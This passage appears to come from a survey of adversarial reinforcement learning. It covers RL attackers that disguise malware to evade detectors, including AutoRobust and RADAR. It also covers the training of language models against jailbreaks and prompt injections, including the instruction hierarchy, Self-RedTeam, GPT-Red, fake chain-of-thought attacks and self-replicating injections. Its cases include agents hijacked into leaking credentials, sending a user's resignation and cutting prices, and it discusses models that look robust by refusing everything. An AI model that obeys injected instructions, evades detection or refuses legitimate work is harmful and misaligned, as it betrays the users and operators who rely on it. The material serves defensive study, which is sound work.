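- An action is one edit from a fixed list, such as adding harmless content or changing a name that the program doesn't depend on.
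- The next state is the edited program.
- The reward is 1 if the detector now classifies the program as harmless, and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when this happens or when the attacker has used up its edits.

The detector is part of the attacker's environment, like the victim in SA-RL. The attacker needs no gradients from the detector, and in the strictest version it sees only whether the detector labels the program malicious. If the reward is 1 for evading detection and 0 otherwise, the expected return without discounting equals the attack success rate, so an agent that evades detection in 30 of 100 episodes has an average return of 0.3. An attacker that seldom succeeds has few rewards to learn from, so some versions also reward each edit that lowers the detector's estimate of how likely the program is to be malicious.

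*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) lists gym-malware, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2018, among the first attacks to use reinforcement learning against malware detectors. Its agent edited Windows programs and saw only whether the detector flagged them as malicious. It evaded detectors, but according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), the trained agents did little better than a policy that picked edits at random.

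Reported success rates were much higher for later attackers. MAB-Malware evaded two research detectors 74% to 97% of the time and commercial antivirus products 32% to 48% of the time, according to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023). The commercial products may have done better because they usually combine several detection methods. Another attacker, RLAttackNet, evaded its creators' own detector in only 19% of cases. These rates come from different detectors, malware and sets of edits, so they don't show which attacker is best. They also don't show how much learning contributed, which would require a comparison with random edits.

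### AutoRobust

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used such an attacker to harden a detector used in a well-known commercial antivirus. They ran 26,200 Windows programs in a sandbox for 150 seconds each. About a third were harmless, and the rest came from three malware families. The detector reads a summary of each run, with 13 lists of items such as files, registry keys (Windows settings), commands and system functions.

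The attacker can add entries to any list and replace entries in any list except the list of system functions, where a replacement might break the program. It can't remove entries, because that would generally require rewriting the source code. If it changes a file's name, the software changes that name everywhere in the report. At each step the attacker chooses the type of edit, the list and how to generate the new text. One option is to replace the entries that an explanation tool identifies as most important to the detector's decision.

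The method, AutoRobust, repeats these steps 15 times:

1. A new agent learns to edit malware reports until the detector accepts them as harmless, with a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 edits per report.
2. The edited reports go into a pool, still labelled as malware.
3. The detector trains for one pass on a mixture of original and edited reports.

The agent edits reports instead of programs because running a new program in the sandbox after every edit would take about seven years on the researchers' equipment. Editing reports takes about 45 hours. This gives the defender an advantage, since a real attacker cannot just edit reports and must produce a working program. To check that the edits were realistic, the researchers reproduced them on a handful of running malware samples and confirmed by hand that the malware still worked.

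Each round uses a new agent because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. For the same reason, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measure robustness with another new agent, not by the detector's accuracy on the edited reports. They train this agent against the finished detector and test it on malware reports that neither has seen. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of reports that the agent gets past the detector. The first three rows are for a detector that separates malware from harmless programs, and the last three are for one that also identifies the malware's family.

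| Detector | Adversarial training | Attack success, 1,000 edits | Attack success, 2,000 edits | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient attacks | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
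| Malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits would let an attacker replace most of it. Training on gradient attacks barely helped, as the argument about impossible programs predicts. AutoRobust brought the success rate close to zero without lowering ordinary accuracy, and did so consistently with different training settings and random seeds. (The paper's text says that the final success rate was always zero, but its own results include the 1.6% and 0.5% in the table.)

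Explanations of the detector's decisions suggest how it improved. At first it relied heavily on file names, which an attacker can easily change. After retraining, it gave more weight to other entries, including the system functions a program uses. These functions became the most important entries in the version that identifies malware families, and they are the only entries the simulated attacker could not replace. The detector has therefore probably learned to rely on what this attacker cannot change, but a malware author who rewrites the source code could change those entries too.

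The experiment was also fairly narrow. It covered three malware families, and the sandbox had no network connection, so some programs may not have shown all their behaviour. The final attacker was new, but it used the same edits and the same kind of training as the attackers that had hardened the detector.

### What AutoRobust guarantees

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector is robust to a given set of edits with probability p if and only if the optimal attack policy has an expected reward of 1 − p. This holds because the reward is 1 for evading detection and 0 for failing, so the expected reward equals the probability of evasion. If the best possible attacker gets 2% of malware past the detector, the detector is robust with probability 0.98.

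For this to say something about a real detector, several conditions have to hold:

- The attacker must be optimal for its set of edits and its limit on their number.
- The set must include every edit that real attackers can make.
- Future malware must resemble the malware in the test.
- The state must contain everything about the report that affects what the attacker should do next.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. A trained attacker gives only an upper bound on robustness, so its results cannot certify a detector. Apart from sampling error, an attack success rate of 1.6% shows that p is at most 0.984. A success rate of zero shows only that p is at most 1, which is true of any detector.

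Training the attacker until it stops improving doesn't solve this, because its policy may be only a local optimum.

The last condition is doubtful too. The agent received only 32 numbers from one of the detector's last layers, not the full report. Reports can contain hundreds of thousands of words and symbols, so two that need different edits could produce almost the same 32 numbers. An attacker who reads the whole report might choose better edits.

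The theorem is still useful for stating exactly what a test has to estimate. The evidence for AutoRobust's robustness, however, comes from the experiments.

### RADAR

Ebrahimi, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, harden detectors that examine the program file itself, without running it. They start from robust optimisation, which treats training as a contest between a detector h with weights φ and an attacker who chooses a modification δ from a permitted set Δ:

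min over φ of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss( h(x + δ), y ) ].

Here x is a program, y is its correct label, and E is the average over programs. The loss is high when the detector is confidently wrong. This is the max-min problem with the signs reversed, because the defender minimises a loss.

A result called Danskin's theorem gives a way to train the detector. Find the modification with the highest loss, then update the weights as if the modified program were an ordinary training example. The difficulty is in finding that modification, so Ebrahimi and colleagues replace the inner maximum with a trained attack policy Π:

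min over φ of E[ loss( h(Π(x)), y ) ].

Training a detector against a learned attacker only approximates training it against the worst case, because the attacker's policy may miss the disguise with the highest loss. For example, if one disguise of a program has a loss of 0.4 and another has a loss of 3.0, and the policy finds only the first, training lowers the 0.4 but may leave the 3.0 unchanged.

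The attack policy chooses from ten edits that add to or change the file's contents while preserving what the program does. It receives a fixed reward when the edited program works and evades the detector, and its only feedback from the detector is the verdict. *Binary Black-Box Attacks Against Static Malware Detectors with Reinforcement Learning*, by much the same group, had introduced a forerunner of this attacker built on gym-malware. The new version is an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses edits and another estimates the reward they will lead to. Picking a single edit is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation during training.

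RADAR alternates between training the attacker and training the detector. The attacker first learns to evade the current detector. Its policy then stays fixed while it generates disguised malware, and the detector trains on this malware until the detector's loss stops changing. The policy chooses edits with some randomness, so it produces different disguises for the same program, and the detector may catch some and miss others.

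Ebrahimi and colleagues tested three detectors on malware from six categories. LGBM uses decision trees and relies mainly on a file's metadata. MalConv is a neural network that reads raw bytes. NonNeg is a neural network already hardened by an earlier method. The table shows the results before RADAR's own hardening, with all six categories combined.

| Detector | Evasion rate, best rival attacker | Evasion rate, RADAR's attacker | Share of RADAR's disguised malware detected |
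|---|---|---|---|
| LGBM | 20.67% | 28.13% | 71.87% |
| MalConv | 17.58% | 22.99% | 77.01% |
| NonNeg | 14.43% | 18.98% | 81.02% |

RADAR's attacker was also the strongest in every malware category. The attackers that used reinforcement learning beat two that didn't, one based on hill climbing (trying changes and keeping those that help) and one based on a copy of the detector.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that hardening reduced attack success sevenfold. They describe this figure as an average in one place and as "up to seven times, on average" in another, so its exact meaning is unclear. The average evasion rate in the table is 23.4%, and a sevenfold reduction would lower it to 3.3%, meaning the detectors would catch about 97% of the disguised malware instead of 77%. The figure can't refer to a rise in detection rates, which were already above 70%.

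The researchers also tracked the share of harmless programs that each detector wrongly flagged. This check is essential because a detector that calls everything malware has an evasion rate of zero.

RADAR's attacker is much weaker than AutoRobust's. It sees only the detector's verdicts, can make only ten kinds of edit, and failed against the unhardened detectors more than 70% of the time. A low evasion rate by this attacker is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate by one that succeeded almost every time before hardening. MAB-Malware evaded research detectors at rates of 74% and above, which also suggests that stronger attacks on this kind of detector exist.

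One experiment tested whether later versions of the detector could withstand the attackers from their own round and all earlier ones. This test would reveal cycling but, as with KataGo, it gives weaker evidence about how the detector would perform against newly trained attackers from outside the series.

### How much the learned attacker adds

Neither hardening result shows that reinforcement learning was necessary. An attacker might succeed mainly because its edits are powerful, in which case choosing them at random would work nearly as well.

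*SoK*, co-written by two of AutoRobust's creators, Tsingenopoulos and Pierazzi, tested this in a rebuilt version of the AutoRobust environment. It compared agents that could see the detector's internal state, agents that could not, and policies that chose every edit at random. Each of the three had 20 runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

The random policies did well, and the researchers attribute much of the overall performance to the available edits alone. Trained agents sometimes did better, and access to the detector's internal state did not always improve results. The gym-malware tests of 2018 found much the same, though their agents edited program files instead of reports.

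The large number of permitted edits probably explains much of this. If each random edit independently had a 0.5% chance of getting a report past the detector, ten edits would succeed about 5% of the time and 1,000 would succeed about 99% of the time. With a limit that high, even a poor strategy succeeds, so the test can't show much difference between good and bad ones. A learned attacker can have a larger advantage when fewer edits are allowed. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that about ten were often enough against the original detector, so a comparison with random edits at that limit would be more informative.

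The result weakens the case for AutoRobust's method more than the case for its hardened detector, which still withstood a newly trained attacker. If random edits produce equally useful training examples, a developer could leave out the reinforcement learning and its 15 rounds of training new agents. The comparison with gradient attacks doesn't show whether reinforcement learning is needed. Those attacks didn't use a learned policy, but they also weren't limited to edits achievable by changing a real program, and that difference alone could explain the whole gap.

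The rebuilt environment may not have been a fair test of the learned attacker. It used a different detector, based on a small language model. Its agents trained for 50,000 steps, the minimum per round that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used for their malware-or-harmless detector, and could not target the entries that an explanation tool picks out. Longer training with better tools might have widened the gap.

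A stronger reply is that random edits may work only while the detector is weak. Once the detector has learned to ignore easily changed names, successful edits become rare, and finding them may take a directed search. Earlier agents failed against retrained detectors, which fits this idea because it shows that successful strategies change from round to round. The ablation in *SoK* measured how well agents attack a detector, not how useful their attacks are for retraining it, so it doesn't test this reply.

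Averages can also understate the threat, since a real attacker can train 20 agents and use the best one.

An experiment could settle the question fairly directly by training one copy of a detector on randomly edited malware and another on an equal amount of malware edited by learned attackers, then testing both against new learned attackers. Until someone does this, AutoRobust is good evidence for training on realistic edits but weak evidence for choosing those edits with reinforcement learning. The same control would be worth running on RADAR. Hill climbing is a stronger baseline than random choice, but that comparison measures attack success, not the value of the attacks as training data.

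### Intrusion detectors that use reinforcement learning

AutoRobust and RADAR use reinforcement learning to train the attacker, and their detectors are ordinary classifiers. Many researchers instead use reinforcement learning to train the detector, especially to spot intrusions in network traffic. *SoK* examined 15 papers on intrusion detection and 15 on evading detectors.

In the simplest design, the state is a record of one network connection, with features such as its duration and the amount of data sent. The action is a label, such as "normal" or "attack", and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The next state is the next record in the dataset.

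*SoK* objects that this isn't a sequential problem. If the records are independent, the label that the agent gives to one has no effect on which comes next. The Bellman equation shows the consequence. The value of giving record s the label a is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)].

Since s′ doesn't depend on a, the last term is the same for every label. The best action is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward, as in ordinary classification.

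The extra term can still do harm. Suppose the agent labels 90% of records correctly and γ is 0.9. The average value of a state is then 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so the term is 8.1. A correct label is worth 9.1 and a wrong one 8.1. The network has to learn a difference of 1 on top of a larger number that doesn't depend on the label, and errors in estimating that number can hide the difference. The agent may also learn patterns in the order of the records that won't exist on a real network.

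Setting γ to zero removes the problem by turning the task into a contextual bandit, in which each decision is treated separately. *SoK* recommends this approach for independent samples. But if the correct labels are available, ordinary supervised training usually makes better use of them. It trains the network on the right label, while a reward of zero only indicates that the chosen label was wrong, which loses considerable information when there are many types of attack to tell apart.

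The objection doesn't apply when the detector's decisions affect what happens next. If the detector blocks a connection, the intruder may try another route. If analysts can investigate only a few alerts an hour, choosing one delays another. One of the 15 papers, by Tong and colleagues, uses adversarial reinforcement learning to decide which alerts to prioritise. Reinforcement learning suits this task much better than labelling a fixed list of records.

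Training a detector by reinforcement learning does not in itself make it harder to evade. If the training data contains no disguised traffic, the agent gets no reward for recognising it. Several of these detectors use deep Q-networks, and tiny changes to the screen defeated that kind of model in Pong. That result doesn't carry over directly, because an intruder can't set a detector's inputs at will and has to send real traffic that still carries out the attack. Gradient attacks on connection records, like those on programs, can therefore produce inputs that don't correspond to any working attack.

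A fair test would use an attacker that modifies the traffic itself. Such attackers exist, and at least four evasion papers in *SoK* deal with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that detectors try to recognise by their traffic. The same hardening loop could in principle train an intrusion detector against these attackers. Ebrahimi and colleagues present RADAR as a general framework that covers network traffic, but their experiments are all on malware, as are those on AutoRobust.

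Some detectors keep learning after deployment so that they can adapt to new attacks. This requires a reward for each decision, so someone must know whether the traffic was malicious. *SoK* lists accurate real-time labels among the assumptions that rarely hold on a live network. If the labels come from the detector's own outputs or from hurried analysts, malicious traffic mislabelled as normal trains the detector to accept more of it.

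## Language models trained against attacker models

The attackers in AutoRobust and RADAR could disguise malware only in ways that kept it malicious. Someone attacking a language model has no such constraint, because any text is a valid input. A model that works as an agent also acts on what it reads, by answering emails, running code and spending money, and a successful attack can make it do any of these for the attacker. Developers harden these models with a similar training loop, in which the attacker is another language model.

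### Jailbreaks, injections and the instruction hierarchy

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden, such as advice on writing malware. The attacker is the user, who might reword the request or present it as part of a story.

A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. For example, a shop might tell its assistant never to reveal a discount code, and a customer might persuade the assistant that the rule no longer applies. An indirect injection, as in PIPETTE's threat model, is hidden in third-party material that an agent reads while it works, and the victim is usually the user.

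Attackers use jailbreaks to get plainly harmful answers, but they can use prompt injections to get any result the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this variety made injections difficult for earlier automated attackers, because no single grader can recognise every kind of success. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use.

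In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule that a model should follow the instruction with the higher privilege when two conflict. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. An email that an agent opens through a tool is at the lowest level, so nothing in it should override the user's request.

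The model is trained to enforce this order itself, using privilege labels included in its input, so it can make mistakes. CapLite instead uses ordinary code to block unauthorised payments, regardless of the model's output.

### Ignoring the attack and finishing the task

Refusing is enough to defeat a jailbreak. The whole request is illegitimate, so the user loses nothing they were entitled to.

An agent facing an indirect injection still has a legitimate request to fulfil. Suppose a user asks for a summary of 20 emails, one of which contains an injection. If the agent stops as soon as it notices the injection, it protects the user's data, but anyone could then disable it by sending such an email. The agent needs to ignore the injection and write the summary.

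Wallace and colleagues reward their defenders for resisting the attack and completing the original task. The simplest way to write this is as a product. Let T be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if it carries out the attack and 0 if it doesn't:

defender's reward = T × (1 − A).

The attacker's reward is 1 if a permitted attack reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, which gives four cases.

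| User's task | Attack | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | Not executed | 1 | 0 |
| Completed | Executed | 0 | 1 |
| Not completed | Not executed | 0 | 0 |
| Not completed | Executed | 0 | 1 |

A user is least likely to notice the attack if the agent also completes the task. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.3-Codex ran a command to upload stored credentials to an outside server, then correctly answered the user's question about Apple's accounts.

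Multiplying T by (1 − A) gives a reward of 0 both to an agent that refuses everything and to one that does both the task and the attack. Adding the two terms would give each of these agents half the maximum reward. But with multiplication, an agent that never completes the task gets 0 whether or not it resists the attack, so it can't learn to resist. The task therefore has to stay possible under attack. For example, when Wallace and colleagues let an attacker replace an image, the new image must preserve the facts needed to answer the user.

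Unlike RARL's game, this one isn't zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to 0 if the agent fails at the task without executing the attack, and to 1 otherwise. The attacker gains nothing by merely disrupting the agent's work.

### Self-RedTeam

In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, self-play is the defence against jailbreaks. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses the same language model as attacker and defender. A round has five steps:

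1. The attacker receives a seed prompt. Half of the seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half resemble them but are harmless, such as a program that reads public government files.
2. The attacker reasons privately and rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons privately, then responds.
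4. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.
5. A simplified version of PPO updates the model for both roles. It normalises the advantages separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical for learning from opposite rewards.

The harmless seeds stop the defender from learning to refuse everything. The defender's main reward has one part for avoiding harmful responses and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the defender gets 2 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless one, and −2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point out of a possible 2. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's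 points, plus a bonus if its rewritten prompt is still as harmful or harmless as the seed.

For a simpler zero-sum version, Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. A judge scores each response from −1 to 1, with 0 for a plain refusal and negative scores for unsafe responses. The defender can always refuse, so its score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the players would not be at equilibrium. (If the defender's responses vary, this argument limits only its average score on each prompt.)

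The proof applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact one is hard to reach in practice. Self-play did not bring KataGo close enough to an equilibrium to withstand the ring attack. The proof also defines "safe" as whatever the judge rates as safe, so the guarantee does not cover prompts that fool the judge.

The table shows attack success rates before and after training for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised harmful prompts. PAIR and X-Teaming are iterative-adaptive attacks. PAIR refines a single prompt, while X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns.

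| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time against every model. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only one message per round, so the defender never trains against attacks that build up over several messages. The paper's headline improvement of up to 95% matches a much easier test, in which Llama 3.1's failure rate on undisguised harmful prompts fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

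Liu and colleagues also trained the largest Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play, in which the attacker evolves. On DAN, a collection of "do anything now" jailbreaks, the attack success rate was about 10% with both methods.

Both figures come from versions that included ordinary supervised examples to preserve the model's conversational ability. Without those examples, self-play lowered the success rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model then won 21.0% of comparisons with GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness, down from 36.9% before training. With the examples, it won 38.1%. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks when neither used the examples, but about the same time when both did.

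Self-play also reduced mode collapse in the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A fixed defender stays vulnerable to any tactic that works, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find others.

### Separate rewards and automatic checks

AdvGame, a method that Paulus and colleagues released in December 2025, trains the attacker and defender as separate models and gives them separate rewards instead of zero-sum ones. In zero-sum training, an attacker can earn reward by sending nonsense that no defender could answer well, and separate rewards avoid this problem. AdvGame's judge also compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one alone, since a judge that scores too high can still rank two responses correctly.

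A short program can grade some tasks without a judge model. IH-Challenge, a training dataset that Guo and colleagues at OpenAI released in March 2026, uses such tasks to train models to follow the instruction hierarchy. Each task has an instruction in a high-priority message, such as never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot in a lower-priority message. The attacker fills the slot, and the program checks whether the model's response breaks the instruction. The instructions are easy to follow without an attack, and a model that refuses everything does not earn a high reward.

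OpenAI used the dataset to train GPT-5 Mini-R. Its score on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks that people wrote for an online game, rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Its score for answering legitimate requests instead of refusing them also rose, from 0.79 to 1.00, so the model did not become more resistant by refusing more often.

Automatic checks also have loopholes. Wallace and colleagues, who expanded this kind of task, describe an attacker that faced a rule against Unicode symbols and asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Another attacker exploited the model's poor counting by requesting a data structure with so many nested levels that the model was liable to get the brackets wrong and break a rule about valid output. Both count as successful attacks in training, although neither teaches the defender much about whose instructions to follow.

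### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, has an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained to find indirect injections against this agent. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, like those in PIPETTE, PISmith and a similar project called RL-Hammer.

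The Atlas attacker can test an injection before committing to it. It sends a candidate to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again, several times if necessary. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

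Testing candidates also makes rewards more common. In the earlier example, an attacker that succeeds once in a hundred tries had no success in 92% of groups of eight, and so learned nothing from them. If the attacker could test 20 independent candidates before each submission and submit one that worked, only 20% of groups would contain no success. Revising candidates in response to the agent's behaviour should lower that share further.

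In one attack that OpenAI describes, the attacker plants a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, the attacker could also steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps.

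OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to ignore such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company gave no success rates from before or after the training, so its account does not show how well the training worked. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### What GPT-Red may change

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a more general attacker. Its training covers web browsing, email, calendars, coding and other tool use, along with direct injections and jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues built most of the training exercises from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. They interrupted the defender partway through a task and let the attacker edit something the defender was about to read.

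For indirect injections, the attacker can change one tool response or a small set of unimportant files. For example, if the defender searches the web, the attacker can replace one search result. It can't change privileged files, such as those containing the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it is replacing.

GPT-Red has no access to the defender's weights and can query the defender only a limited number of times. But it sometimes receives the defender's complete run, often with the probability of each token, which is much more than most real attackers would get.

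Programs and language models check every attack before it can earn a reward. They may require a fake tool response to match the format of a real one, or limit its length. Without these checks, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things an outsider couldn't control, such as how the search tool works. AutoRobust restricted edits to malware reports for the same reason.

Jailbreaks need different checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation, since the response would give the user no new information. Another rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

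### The self-play loop

Each round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. The program selects a task, including a conversation and any files, and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. It gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
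4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's run, and the defender continues from there.
6. The program calculates rewards based on whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The attacker works on a simulated computer, where it can edit an attack in a file or write a script that tests many variations at once. In one exercise, it identified a secret PIN by using its queries to narrow down the possibilities. Using an attacker that had not trained for the task, Wallace and colleagues also compared revising an attack in response to feedback with making independent attempts. Revising succeeded more often for the same number of queries.

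In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often reused a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different attacks. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. The Go researchers had proposed a similar remedy for KataGo, but with a varied population of attackers instead of defenders.

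The researchers also looked for cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. They tested attackers from different stages of a smaller self-play run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, so the attacker wasn't forgetting old skills as it learned new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did worse on unfamiliar models.

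A further comparison used the same kind of defender against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could also query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out direct injections and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence for self-play than a comparison between two released models, which differ in many other ways.

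GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. The defenders included OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. Earlier attackers had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

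### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of a 2025 competition in which people attacked language-model agents with indirect prompt injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Training explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack. It did much better once it could query the target and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

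GPT-Red has also attacked a live system, an AI agent that Andon Labs had installed to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent took requests over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. By posing as a trusted administrator, it then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

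In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios. The untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easier scenarios, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

During development, an early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks. The attacker writes text that imitates a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the target treats it as its own earlier reasoning. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Choquette-Choo compares this to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already verified it. Ye and colleagues discovered the attack independently at about the same time.

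These attacks expose a weakness in the instruction hierarchy. Ranking the sources of text helps only if the model identifies where each piece of text came from. If a model treats a web page as its own reasoning, it may follow the page's instructions without detecting any conflict.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, and the results differ widely. "Sol" is the version of GPT-5.6 that the announcement covers.

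| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections using fake chains of thought | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, and GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded against Sol |
| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-5.6 succeeded in over 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red repeating the 2025 competition | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None succeeded |

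GPT-5.6 resists fake chains of thought far better than GPT-5.1, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had learned the instruction hierarchy without facing strong learned attackers, and several other models were released between it and GPT-5.6. The attacks in this test also came from an attacker that specialised in the technique. It succeeded against GPT-5.6 about 4% of the time, roughly 80 times the overall rate for GPT-Red's direct injections, so a very low average success rate can hide a technique that works much more often.

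The held-out tests are the most demanding in the table. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of this training. GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models on all of these tests, but on the hardest one it failed in nearly half the cases. Wallace and colleagues warn that noise in the tests can prevent any model from reaching 100%, so some of those failures may be grading errors or unfinished tasks rather than successful attacks.

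The perfect result on human-written attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attacks were static. People wrote them in 2025 against other models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red's attempts to repeat the competition are a better test because it could revise its attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates on indirect injections from an August 2026 update: 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

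These rates count individual attempts, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 counts scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one working attack, so the two figures can't be compared as a before and after. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 18 attempts and a 90% chance within 60. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* also points out that such a rate adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. But real attempts are not independent. If the successes come from a few weak scenarios, repeating an attack in other scenarios might never work.

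GPT-Red had also finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6. It could adapt individual attacks to the new model, but its training had covered only models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would use a version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6, just as the KataGo and AutoRobust tests used new attackers.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which built both the attacker and the defender. They exaggerate the risk in one way, because the repeated competition left out the monitoring and other system-level safeguards that surround a released model. But they may understate the risk from images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, because GPT-Red had less training on these and is probably worse at testing them. X-Teaming's success against Self-RedTeam suggests that multi-turn attacks deserve particular attention.

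A model can also look robust by refusing legitimate work, just as a malware detector can catch all malware by flagging every program. OpenAI says it tested for this and that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures for performance on legitimate tasks or for unnecessary refusals.

### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some injections can spread from one agent to another. These self-replicating injections make an agent copy them into its output, where other agents may read them. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm.

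The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (2026), quoting OpenAI's post at length in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, reports that the company found these attacks in June, during GPT-5.6's adversarial training. The attackers tried them because OpenAI had given them the extra goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could see it, mostly in email and calendar tasks.

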